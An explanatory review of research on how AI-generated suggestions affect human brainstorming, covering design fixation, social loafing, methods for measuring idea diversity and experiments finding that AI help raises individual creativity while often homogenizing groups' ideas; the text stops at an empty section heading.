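# How AI suggestions affect human idea generation: fixation, over-reliance and diversity

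## Brainstorming, fixation and machine suggestions

Brainstorming means producing many ideas about a problem before anyone judges them. Many people now brainstorm with a language model such as ChatGPT, so they read ready-made ideas while their own are still forming. A machine's suggestion may be a word, a phrase, an image or a complete idea. Psychologists began studying whether such material widens or narrows people's ideas well before machines could supply it. They first studied the influence of colleagues in a meeting, and later that of pictures given to engineers. Most of the concepts in current studies of AI-assisted brainstorming come from that work.

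### Osborn's rules and the nominal group

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised brainstorming in the 1950s with four rules: hold back criticism, welcome wild ideas, aim for quantity, and combine or improve ideas already suggested. The last rule assumes that hearing other people's ideas helps. Osborn wrote in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

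Testing this takes some care, because four people will nearly always produce more ideas than one. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block had some people brainstorm for 12 minutes in groups of four and others for the same time alone. To make the comparison fair, they pooled the lists of four solitary workers and counted any repeated idea once. Researchers call such a pool a nominal group, meaning a group in name only. Its score is what one would expect from four people if talking to each other neither helped nor hurt them, so any gap between its score and a real group's measures the effect of the interaction. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones, whereas Osborn had claimed an advantage of about that size for working in a group.

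*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference. The evidence on quality is much less clear. Nominal groups did better in all six studies that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but that sum largely depends on the number of ideas. Other measures, such as average quality or the number of good ideas, showed no consistent pattern.

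Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why groups lose ideas. Fear of other people's judgment explained little of the loss. Most of it came from production blocking, which occurs because only one person can speak at a time. While the others wait, they may forget their ideas, drop them as no longer relevant, or find that listening interferes with their thinking. Someone working with a machine does not have to wait for a turn, so the finding is little evidence against machine suggestions as such. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014) traces later research on the possibility that, without blocking, other people's ideas might improve both the quantity and the quality of one's own, depending on how those ideas affect the person who reads them.

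### Fixation on an example

The best-known evidence that seeing an idea can hinder idea generation comes from a 1991 engineering design study by Jansson and Smith. They asked student designers, each working alone, to design a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants received only the written problem, while the others also received a picture of an existing solution. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) note in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* that both groups produced a similar number of designs, but the designs of the people who had seen the picture were closer to it.

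A designer may copy a feature from an example because it is a good one, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of fixation. Jansson and Smith therefore used examples with serious faults. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, reused the three tasks with teams of engineering students. The brief for the measuring cup asked for continuously variable amounts, but the cup in the picture could measure only in fixed steps. The "spill-proof" coffee cup could leak, and the rack made it very hard to mount a bicycle in the middle. After the last session, Howard and colleagues showed the teams which features of the examples to look for and asked them to count how many appeared in their own designs: measuring devices that worked only in steps or had no overflow, coffee cups that leaked or had a straw or a mouthpiece, and racks that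 sat on top of the car and used suction cups or tyre rails. A designer may have good reason to include a straw, but it is hard to attribute a repeated leak in a spill-proof cup to good judgment.

Jansson and Smith called this design fixation, a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) reports that participants kept copying from the example even when the instructions told them to avoid particular features of it. The 1991 study found the effect in experienced designers as well as students, according to *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006).

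According to Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, later attempts to replicate the finding had largely failed, and apparent fixation was closely related to people's familiarity with existing examples. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, gave the rack and coffee cup design problems to 89 undergraduates who were not designers. One group saw no example, a second saw a faulty example with a description of its elements, and a third saw the faulty example with instructions not to reproduce its problems. The second group showed fixation but the third did not, which contradicts the 1991 result and suggests that a specific warning can prevent fixation.

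It is also unclear how much people copy without noticing. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that design problems have several parts, and that a designer may knowingly reuse a working part of the example to spend effort on the rest. This is a fair objection to studies that count any shared feature as fixation, though a weaker one when the shared feature is a flaw. Whether the copying is deliberate matters less to someone running an idea session than to a psychologist. In the broad sense, fixation is staying close to an example or an earlier idea when other directions are open, whether or not the person is aware of it.

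### Fixation on other people's ideas

In 2011, Smith and Nicholas Kohn studied fixation again, using other people's ideas instead of pictures. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes their three experiments. Undergraduates spent twenty minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. Half of them could read the ideas of three other group members in a chat window. The rest worked independently, and the researchers pooled their lists into nominal groups. The nominal groups again had more ideas, which also fell into more categories. Flexibility, the number of categories a person's ideas cover, can change independently of fluency.

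In the second experiment, each participant had one partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters. This let Kohn and Smith control how many ideas the participant read. They showed each person between one and twenty typical ideas from the most common categories in the first experiment, such as transportation or food. People who saw many of these ideas produced ideas that were less novel and covered fewer categories, and they seldom reached the uncommon categories they hadn't been shown. They produced more ideas per category, so the total number did not change significantly, and counting ideas alone would not have revealed the effect.

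The third experiment tested whether a break reduces fixation. Participants read typical ideas during the first half of the session only. Those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86% more ideas in the second half, and explored 57% more categories, than those who continued without a break. The break made no difference to people who had seen no ideas in the first half, as expected if breaks work by reducing fixation. These large effects deserve some caution because Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, describes its own findings on breaks as mixed.

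Kohn and Smith chose commonplace ideas, so the second experiment does not show what effect twenty unusual ones would have had. A narrower search is also sometimes useful, and Kohn and Smith recommend interaction when the aim is to explore a few categories in depth.

### Why a suggestion might help, and why it might not

The case for suggestions rests on a theory of memory. *How the group affects the mind* (Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) models idea generation as a repeated search through associative memory, in which one piece of knowledge calls up others related to it. In each search, a person first activates some body of knowledge and then uses it to produce an idea. Someone else's idea can help with the first stage, an effect called cognitive stimulation. For example, a student who has been thinking only about parking reads a suggestion about the library and recalls much that they already knew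 about libraries but might never have thought of otherwise. Cognitive stimulation should matter most to people working alone, who tend to follow a single train of thought.

There is some evidence that exposure to ideas can help people generate their own. Nijstad and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, found that people moved from one category to another faster when they were exposed to ideas. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* draws on computer simulations of associative memory, which suggest that groups can reach ideas that individuals are less likely to have on their own.

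The same view of memory also supports the opposite prediction, that a suggestion acts as an anchor and keeps the search for ideas close to it. An idea that someone has just read is highly active in memory, and it may keep coming to mind in place of others. Or it may shape how the person understands the problem, so that they search only the part of it that the idea drew their attention to.

Perttula and Liikkanen add an explanation that requires no mental block. If an example is one that most people would have thought of anyway, a person who has already seen it can no longer contribute it as their own, and their count of categories falls for purely statistical reasons. In an earlier study, they gave half the participants examples before the start and the other half the same kind of help twenty minutes in. The people who saw the examples first covered significantly fewer categories. That fits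 their explanation, but these participants also produced ideas from some of the examples' own categories, so the study could not rule out ordinary copying. A drop in variety after exposure to examples is therefore not, by itself, proof of fixation.

Stimulation and anchoring can both happen in one session, and the balance seems to depend heavily on the suggestion. Howard and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Agogué and colleagues that compared two kinds of example. One kind added an original element to a product, and people who saw it had more original ideas than people who saw no example. The other kind only specified the product further in a familiar way, and people who saw it had fewer and less creative ideas than people who saw no example. Perttula and Liikkanen likewise found that people copied most when the examples were statistically common. On this evidence, obvious suggestions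 are the riskiest. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found more fixation among people who sketched with an AI image generator than among those who had no such help.

### Loafing, cues and ideas ready to copy

A capable partner can also affect how hard a person tries. Social loafing is the reduction of effort by people who work with others. Diehl and Stroebe give two main reasons for it: nobody can tell who contributed what, and each person's contribution seems dispensable. Harkins and Petty separated the two in 1982 by having participants write uses for an object on cards and drop them into a common container, so that no one was identifiable. Those who believed that everybody had the same object produced fewer ideas than those who believed that each person had a different one. Kerr and Bruun found in 1983 that people led to believe they were less able worked less when only the best score in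 the group would count. Of the older experiments, this is perhaps the closest to the situation of a person working with a fluent language model.

Loafing did not explain most of the loss in human groups. Diehl and Stroebe told 48 German high-school students either that their ideas would be assessed individually or that they would be pooled. Individual assessment raised output, but groups still produced much less than people working alone. Loafing may account for a larger share of any loss when people work with a machine, because they no longer have to wait their turn but still have a capable partner to rely on.

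How much of the work people can leave to a tool depends on what it supplies. Older systems mostly supplied cues, meaning single words or short phrases that a person has to develop. One example is *Spinneret* (Bae, Kwon and colleagues, 2020), a program for drawing mind maps, which are diagrams of linked concepts that branch out from a central topic. Spinneret starts from a concept on the user's map and takes a partly random walk through ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts and the links between them. It then suggests a concept from somewhere along the walk, without explaining the connection. Bae and colleagues left the explanation out on purpose, because working out how two concepts might be related can lead to a new idea.

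A language model can offer a finished idea. It is trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Given a request and whatever the user has already written, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats this until the idea is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different ideas, though likely wordings come up more often than unlikely ones.

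*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) argues persuasively that a tool that suggests complete ideas is a different kind of tool from one that offers cues. People have to develop a cue before it is useful. A complete idea can also stimulate their thinking, but they can copy it straight onto the list instead of developing it. At every step, they must decide whether to think of something themselves or ask for a suggestion, and if they ask, whether to rework the suggestion or use it unchanged.

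Putting in less effort when a program supplies ideas is not necessarily a failing. A program, unlike a colleague, has no reason to resent a partner who stops trying. Stieglitz and colleagues coined the term "smart loafing" in 2022 for cutting one's effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently. This becomes over-reliance when people take so much from the program, or do so little themselves, that the result serves its purpose less well. Fifty competent slogans copied in five minutes may be all that a small shop needs, but they are less useful to a company that brought ten people together for their different points of view.

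Anyone who runs a brainstorming session with a language model, or reads a study of one, has three questions to ask. The first is whether ideas become less varied, either within one person's list or across everyone's ideas. When different people's ideas become more similar, this is called homogenization. The second is how much people take from the model and how much of their own thinking it replaces. The third is how the task affects the results, since almost any suggestion can fit into a film plot, while a defined engineering problem may have room for very few.

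## How to measure whether ideas became more or less varied

Brainstorming with AI can change the quality of single ideas (such as how original or useful judges find them), the spread of one person's ideas, and the spread of the idea pool, meaning all the ideas that a group of people produce, whether or not they worked together. These three need not change together. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) distinguish creativity, a property of an idea, from diversity, a property of a set of ideas. They scored the originality of each idea on its own and calculated diversity from the whole set.

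### One person's list and the whole pool

Suppose four people list ways to improve a university, and a researcher sorts their ideas into categories such as transportation (a), food (b) and housing (c). The table shows which categories each person covers alone and with AI.

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | a, b, c | a, b, c, d, e |
| Person 2 | a, d, e | a, b, c, d, f |
| Person 3 | b, f, g | a, b, c, d, e |
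| Person 4 | c, h, i | a, b, c, e, f |
| Categories per person | 3 | 5 |
| Categories in the pool | 9 | 6 |
| Mean pairwise overlap | 0.10 | 0.72 |

With AI, each person's flexibility rises from three categories to five, but the pool shrinks from nine categories to six, because everyone now covers a, b and c and nobody covers g, h or i. A researcher who measured only individual lists or only the pool would miss that AI broadened each person's ideas while narrowing the group's.

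The overlap between two people is the number of categories they share, divided by the number of different categories in their two lists together. Working alone, Persons 1 and 2 share only category a out of five (a, b, c, d and e), so their overlap is 1/5, or 0.20. Person 1 has the same overlap with Persons 3 and 4, and the other three pairs share nothing. The mean over the six pairs is therefore 0.60/6 = 0.10. With AI, Persons 1 and 3 have identical lists, so their overlap is 1. Each of the other five pairs shares four categories out of six, an overlap of 0.67. The mean rises to 0.72, which shows clear homogenization.

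Which result matters depends on what happens to the ideas next. Someone who will choose from their own list benefits from a more varied list, even if a stranger's list contains the same ideas. A company that collects everybody's lists needs variety across the whole pool. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) adds that screening and refinement can improve a company's existing ideas but cannot add diversity that was missing from the start. Researchers can expect the two levels to diverge. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) starts from the possibility that working with a language model raises individual creativity while reducing the diversity of the group's ideas.

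### Counting categories and unique ideas

The most transparent measure is the number of categories the ideas cover. Researchers draw up a list of categories, ask at least two people to sort the ideas without knowing which came from participants with AI, and check that the sorters agree. They then count the categories covered by each participant's ideas and by the pooled ideas.

The result depends on how broad the categories are. If the researcher in the example had treated a, b and c as a single category, "campus services", average flexibility would have risen only from 2.5 to 3 with AI, instead of from 3 to 5. The pool would still have shrunk, from seven categories to four. A finding that appears with both broad and narrow categories deserves more trust than one that appears with only one of them.

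Another common measure is the share of unique ideas, which researchers define in two ways. The first is the number of different ideas divided by the total number of ideas. If each category in the example stands for one idea, the people working alone have 12 ideas, of which nine are different, a share of 75%. With AI, they have 20 ideas, of which six are different, a share of 30%. The second is the share of ideas that only one person had, which is 50% (six out of 12) for the people working alone and 0% with AI.

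The fall from 75% to 30% is partly due to the larger number of ideas. The more ideas a group lists, the more often it repeats itself, so the share of different ideas tends to fall even if nobody's thinking has narrowed. Comparing equal numbers of ideas corrects for this. Twelve ideas drawn at random from the 20 would contain 5.7 different ones on average, or 48%, so about 18 of the 45 percentage points in the fall come from the longer lists. Raw category counts have the opposite bias, because a group with more ideas has more chances to hit a new category.

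Counts also ignore how evenly the ideas fall across categories. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for metaphors about time and had another model label what each response compared time to. The 617 responses that settled on one metaphor contained eleven different comparisons, which sounds fairly varied, but 85% of them used a river. An "effective number" takes this into account. For category shares p, it is

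exp(−Σ p ln p),

and it gives the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied. For the time metaphors it was 1.86. In the worked example it falls from 8.5 to 5.8, close to the plain counts, because no category dominates either pool.

### Measuring the distance between ideas

Sorting thousands of ideas by hand is slow, so many studies use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the meaning of a text and can be pictured as an arrow. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

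The usual measure of diversity is the mean of this distance over all pairs of ideas. For N ideas whose embeddings z all have length 1, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) gives it as

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − zᵢ · zⱼ),

where the sum runs over every pair once. The product zᵢ · zⱼ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which for arrows of length 1 yields the cosine.

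For example, three ideas could have embeddings of only two numbers each: A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). For A and B, the product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so their distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. For A and C, the product is 0 and the distance is 1. For B and C, the product is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. The mean distance is 1.6/3 = 0.53, and the median is 0.4. A few very unusual ideas can raise the mean but barely change the median. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the median as their main measure, then checked it against the mean and the average distance of the ideas from their centre.

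The same formula works for one person's list or for a whole pool, but the pool's score reveals very little about individual lists. If 50 people write ten ideas each, their 500 ideas form 124,750 pairs. The same person wrote both ideas in only 2,250 of these pairs, less than 2%. To measure how widely each person searched, researchers have to calculate each person's score separately.

Mean and median distance can also overstate variety when ideas cluster. Suppose ten people submit one idea each, with five submitting the same idea and the other five all submitting a second, unrelated one. Of the 45 pairs, the 25 that join the two groups have a distance of 1, and the other 20 have a distance of 0. The mean distance is then 0.56 and the median is 1, the same median that ten unrelated ideas would have. The average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour distinguishes the two cases, because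 it is 0 for the two groups and 1 for the ten unrelated ideas.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures. It distinguished variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fall across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). Su and colleagues built collections of 10,000 items in which only one of the three increased step by step, and checked whether each measure put the collections in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did well, though not perfectly, on artificial data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average correlation with the correct order dropped to about half. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. They recommend nearest-neighbour distance for variety and, for general use, graph entropy, which is calculated from a network built from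 the embeddings.

Their collections are far larger than those in a typical brainstorming study, and Wikipedia sentences are not ideas, so the ranking of the measures may not hold there. Mean pairwise distance is also the measure readers will see most often, so it is sensible to look for a category count alongside it and to be more cautious about results without one.

### What else can move an embedding score

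A similarity score means little without a comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined a widely discussed claim that language models converge on the same answers. The claim was based on counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, which looked extreme because responses to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. But responses that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Some convergence remained after this correction, but much less than the original comparison had suggested. A brainstorming study should compare people who used AI with people who did the same task without it.

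Embedding similarity depends on wording as well as content. Among the fitness product ideas that Deng and colleagues examined, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were phrased so differently. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. People vary their phrasing more than models do, so embeddings exaggerate how much more varied human ideas are. Deng and colleagues therefore classified each idea along three dimensions instead of relying on embeddings.

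How much homogenization a study finds depends on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026), which describes a software package from Su and colleagues' group, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model meant to capture meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine ones. With a model meant to capture style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the machine ones. A researcher could therefore report severe homogenization or none from the same essays. For a study of ideas, the comparison based on meaning is the relevant one.

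Models that supposedly capture the same thing can also disagree. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had people write short stories with or without AI and measured similarity with seven embedding models, some aimed more at content and some more at style. Among writers rewarded for originality, stories written with AI were more similar according to five models and less similar according to two. The two decreases were small, and the tests looked only for an increase in similarity, so they are not evidence that AI made stories more varied. But a researcher could use such disagreement to pick a model that gave the desired answer. Jo and Raghavan guarded against this by choosing their measures before the experiment and interpreting the overall pattern. Even so, agreement among seven measures of the same stories is weaker evidence than agreement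 among seven experiments.

Length can also distort the score. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 online comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The writers and topics stayed the same, but under one embedding model the mean similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Under a second model, designed for comparing sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and under a third it barely changed. This matters in a brainstorming study if people type short phrases and the AI supplies full sentences.

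As a quick check, Liu and Shu suggest replacing every text with a random one of the same length, drawn from all groups together, and recalculating the difference between the groups. Any remaining difference must come from length. When they applied this to an earlier finding that conservative comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022, length alone reproduced 81% of the effect. One way to correct for length is to compare texts only with others of similar length.

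Randomized experiments are less exposed to this problem. Liu and Shu reanalysed the stories from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser and found that AI-assisted stories were still more alike under all three embedding models. The AI-assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer, and controlling for length made the effect smaller and only borderline significant (p = 0.06). A popular correction, which subtracts the average embedding from every text and then rescales the results to length 1, reversed the finding under all three models, making the AI-assisted stories appear more varied. Their embeddings were closer to the average, so subtracting it left a small remainder, mostly noise, which the rescaling magnified.

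### Machine-written ideas in the pool

If four people copy the same suggestion onto their lists, the pool of ideas becomes less varied even though their own thinking may not have changed. Whether to count the copied ideas depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company that will choose from the final lists should count everything on them. A psychologist who wants to know whether suggestions narrow people's own search for ideas should separate the ideas people wrote from the ones they copied. That requires a record of what the AI showed each person. Jo and Raghavan kept such a record and traced which passages in the final texts had first appeared in the AI's responses.

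Comparing people who took a lot from the AI with people who took little gives limited evidence of how the AI affects variety, because people choose how much to take. Those who took little might have written something unusual anyway.

The opposite mistake happens when people in the comparison group secretly use AI. This would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so an online study that takes no precautions can underestimate homogenization or miss it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses from online workers but left the responses out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. Jo and Raghavan blocked pasting from outside, ended the session of anyone who repeatedly left the full-screen window, and checked whether people paused and revised as writers normally do.

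### Counting people instead of pairs

If fifty people write one story each, the stories form 1,225 pairs, but the similarity scores for those pairs are not independent. Each story belongs to 49 pairs, so one unusual story lowers the similarity of all 49. Averaging each person's similarity to everyone else gives 50 scores, but these also depend on one another, because each is calculated from the other people's stories. An ordinary significance test on either set of scores makes the result look more certain than it is.

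Jo and Raghavan dealt with this by using a leave-one-participant-out jackknife. It removes one person together with every pair that person belongs to, recalculates the group's mean similarity, puts the person back and repeats this for everyone. If the mean moves a lot depending on who is missing, it is uncertain. For n people, the standard error is

√[ (n − 1)/n × Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² ],

where mᵢ is the mean without person i and m̄ is the average of these means.

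In the worked example, the mean overlap of the people working alone is 0.10. Leaving out Person 1 lowers it to 0, because every shared category involves that person. Leaving out any one of the others raises it to 0.13. The jackknife formula then gives a standard error of 0.10, whereas treating the six pairs as independent would have given 0.045. For the lists made with AI, the jackknife standard error is also about 0.10, so the difference of 0.62 between the two conditions has a standard error of about 0.14 if different people made the two sets of lists. Four people are too few for a real test, but the steps are the same with 50.

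If each person contributes ten ideas, all ten must be removed together. Removing one person at a time is not enough if people influence one another. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, for instance, participants saw ideas from earlier participants in the same condition. With a design like that, or when people brainstorm in teams, it is safer to remove a whole chain or team at a time.

### When similar answers are a good result

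Some tasks call for similar answers. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) divide tasks into eight types by which differences matter. A question with a single correct answer should get the same answer every time. Answers to a mathematical problem should agree, but the methods may vary. Design problems call for different solution strategies, and creative writing calls for differences in plot, genre or setting. They designed the scheme for language model output, but the reasoning applies equally to people's ideas.

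The type of task also affects which measure works. Jain and colleagues asked 11 people whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, and compared the majority's answers with several automatic measures. Embedding distance had a correlation of 0.78 with people's judgments overall, but only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer. Three language models, given instructions on which differences matter for the type of task, reached 0.90 to 0.94. Their advantage largely disappeared for creative writing, where they scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, against 0.79 for embeddings. For design problems they scored between 0.83 and 1.00, against 0.66 for embeddings. These figures are rough, with only 15 pairs per type of task, but embeddings seem a reasonable choice for film plots and a poorer one for engineering solutions. Using one language model to judge another's ideas also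 risks bias, because such judges tend to favor text that resembles their own, as Schaeffer and colleagues note.

Requirements alone can make ideas similar. In a second experiment, Jo and Raghavan asked for a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera and supplied its zoom, battery life and available colours. Two good pitches will probably both mention the zoom, and that overlap isn't evidence that AI narrowed anyone's thinking. A group without AI faces the same requirements, which is another reason to include one.

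Studies should measure quality alongside diversity. A pool of irrelevant ideas would be extremely varied, so a rise in diversity may only mean that more of the ideas are irrelevant. Jo and Raghavan checked for this by comparing the similarity of texts that had received the same quality score. When a task has specific requirements, a simple version of this check is to discard the ideas that don't meet them and measure the variety of the rest.

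### A checklist for reading a diversity claim

1. Does the claim concern single ideas, each person's list or the whole pool?
2. Did a comparable group do the same task without AI, and what kept that group from using it?
3. Did the researchers compare equal numbers of ideas of similar length?
4. Does a count of categories agree with the embedding score?
5. Did they choose the embedding model in advance, and does the result hold with another one?
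6. Did they count ideas copied from the AI, and does that fit their question?
7. Does the margin of error reflect the number of people or teams, rather than the number of pairs?
8. Would good answers to this task differ from one another, and did the varied ideas meet its requirements?

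## Comparing the ideas of people with and without AI

The most direct way to learn how AI suggestions affect a group's ideas is to give everyone the same task, randomly choose who gets suggestions, and compare the results. Most such experiments have found that the suggestions make people's ideas more similar to each other. One large experiment found the opposite, probably because its comparison group was also reading other people's ideas.

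### Stories that start from an AI plot

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer a setting (the open seas, the jungle or another planet) and a level of AI help. 95 people wrote alone, 100 could request one three-sentence plot from GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and 98 could request up to five. Writers could not change the prompt, chat with the model or copy and paste its text.

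Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI plots. Stories from the one-plot group scored 5.4% higher on novelty and 3.7% higher on usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. For the five-plot group, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Usefulness here meant suitability for the audience and promise as a book. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a short word test of creativity beforehand, while high scorers did about equally well with or without AI. The writers' own ratings of their stories did not differ between the groups.

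To compare the pools of stories, Doshi and Hauser scored each story from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the average of all the other stories in its group. Similarity was 0.87 points higher in the one-plot group than among people who wrote alone, and 0.72 points higher in the five-plot group, so offering five plots instead of one made little difference. Both increases are small on a 100-point scale, but they equal roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories.

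The likely reason is that writers wrote stories similar to the plot they had read. Doshi and Hauser compared each assisted story with the first plot its writer had received, and each unaided story with a randomly chosen plot on the same topic. The assisted stories were about 5% more similar to their comparison plots than the unaided stories were.

About 88% of the people who could ask for a plot did. Doshi and Hauser kept the other 12% in the analysis because people who seek help may differ from those who don't, so dropping them would have undermined the random assignment. Keeping them probably makes the effect of reading a plot look slightly smaller than it is. But part of the measured similarity may come from the assisted stories being longer, as Liu and Shu's reanalysis suggested.

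Doshi and Hauser compare the outcome to a social dilemma. Each writer gains by using AI, but if everyone does, readers have a narrower range of stories to choose from.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski reached a similar result in the same year, in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*. Their study had 36 participants and compared ChatGPT with another creativity tool rather than with no tool. Different participants' ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used the other tool. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the effects on creativity in that study as mixed.

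### ChatGPT, a web search or neither

Lee and Chung published a series of experiments in 2024 that tested whether ChatGPT makes people more creative. The experiments had 1,701 participants and used GPT-3.5, according to *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). The tasks included thinking of a gift, designing a toy from everyday objects and finding a new use for a household item. Lee and Chung randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, search the web or rely on their own ideas, and each person submitted one idea. Outside judges rated the ChatGPT users' ideas as more creative, on average, than those from either other group.

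In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton business school re-examined the same ideas to see how much they differed from one another. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, they accept that ChatGPT improved the individual ideas but argue that it made the pool less diverse. The Mack Institute, the Wharton research centre where they work, reported in its announcement *New in Nature* that the loss of diversity was statistically significant in 37 of 45 comparisons. These comparisons came from five experiments, so many of them looked at the same ideas in different ways and are not separate evidence.

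The paper's most quoted number, 94%, comes from a single task in which participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94% of ideas shared a concept with at least one other idea in their group. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The other 6% counted as unique, compared with 100% in the human-only group, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine.

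The 94% figure is the share of ideas that overlapped with at least one other idea. It does not mean that 94% of the ideas were the same, or that ChatGPT removed 94% of the variety. Suppose a group submits 100 ideas, of which six are unique. If the other 94 form 47 matching pairs, the pool contains 53 different concepts, but if all 94 are versions of one toy, it contains seven. The figure would be 94% in both cases. The second case seems closer to what happened, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that nearly all the suggestions clustered around the same concept. The percentage also tends to rise with group size.

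It is less clear which comparison group did best on the toy task. Knowledge at Wharton describes a "human-only group" whose ideas were all unique, while Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches had the most unique concepts. Both accounts can be true, because if no ideas overlap within either group, the larger group has more unique concepts.

Many participants typed similar requests, which probably contributed to the overlap, because a model given the same request repeatedly draws its answers from the same set of likely responses. One of the five experiments showed no clear loss of diversity. Meincke and his colleagues attribute this to the task, which was so constrained that even people without ChatGPT had little room to differ. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that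 Lee and Chung designed their everyday tasks to assess individual creativity, not the diversity of a group. This does not explain why nine strangers chose the same name for a toy, but it does limit how far the result applies to groups such as product teams.

### An experiment in which AI made the pool more varied

Ashkinaze and colleagues used the alternate uses task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object. Their 844 volunteers came from 48 countries, most of them through a newsletter for creative professionals or a Reddit forum. Each participant saw several example uses for a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle, ranked them by creativity and then submitted one of their own. Most people did this for several objects, which gave 3,414 ideas in all.

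In the control condition, all the examples came from people. Each participant saw the six most recent ideas from a chain of earlier participants, then added their own. After 20 people, the chain started again with ideas from an older collection. In the other conditions, Ashkinaze and colleagues mixed ideas from GPT-3.5 with the human ones, using two AI ideas for low exposure and more for high exposure. Only some participants saw labels on the AI ideas. Without a length instruction, GPT-3.5 wrote ideas about 25 words long, which would have made them easy to recognize, so the researchers prompted it for about five words, the average length of a human idea.

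High exposure to AI ideas made the pool of ideas more varied. To measure this, Ashkinaze and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 ideas from each condition and calculated the median distance between them. They report the difference as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. Comparing high exposure with the control condition gave a delta of 0.31 when the AI ideas had labels and 0.26 when they did not. A delta of 0.31 means that a high-exposure sample was more varied than a control sample about two times out of three. Low exposure had a much smaller effect without labels (0.11) and no significant effect with them.

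The gap also widened over time. In the control condition, the distance between ideas (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell by 0.39 points with each new person in the chain, or about seven points from the first person to the twentieth. The trend with high exposure was 0.53 to 0.57 points per person higher than in the control condition, so variety held steady or rose slightly.

However, the ideas were no more original. A language model trained on human ratings gave similar scores to the ideas in all five conditions (p = 0.97). Labels also had no overall effect, but among participants who considered themselves less creative, seeing more AI ideas influenced their answers less when the ideas were labeled. Participants who considered themselves highly creative responded the same way with or without labels.

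The evidence for greater diversity is good but not as strong as its p-value of 0.001 suggests. Each combination of object and condition had only seven chains, so the repeated samples of 50 all came from the same 140 or so ideas. Resampling those ideas does not show what would have happened with seven new chains. The p-values for the trends over time are higher, at 0.02 and 0.03.

### Why the results differ

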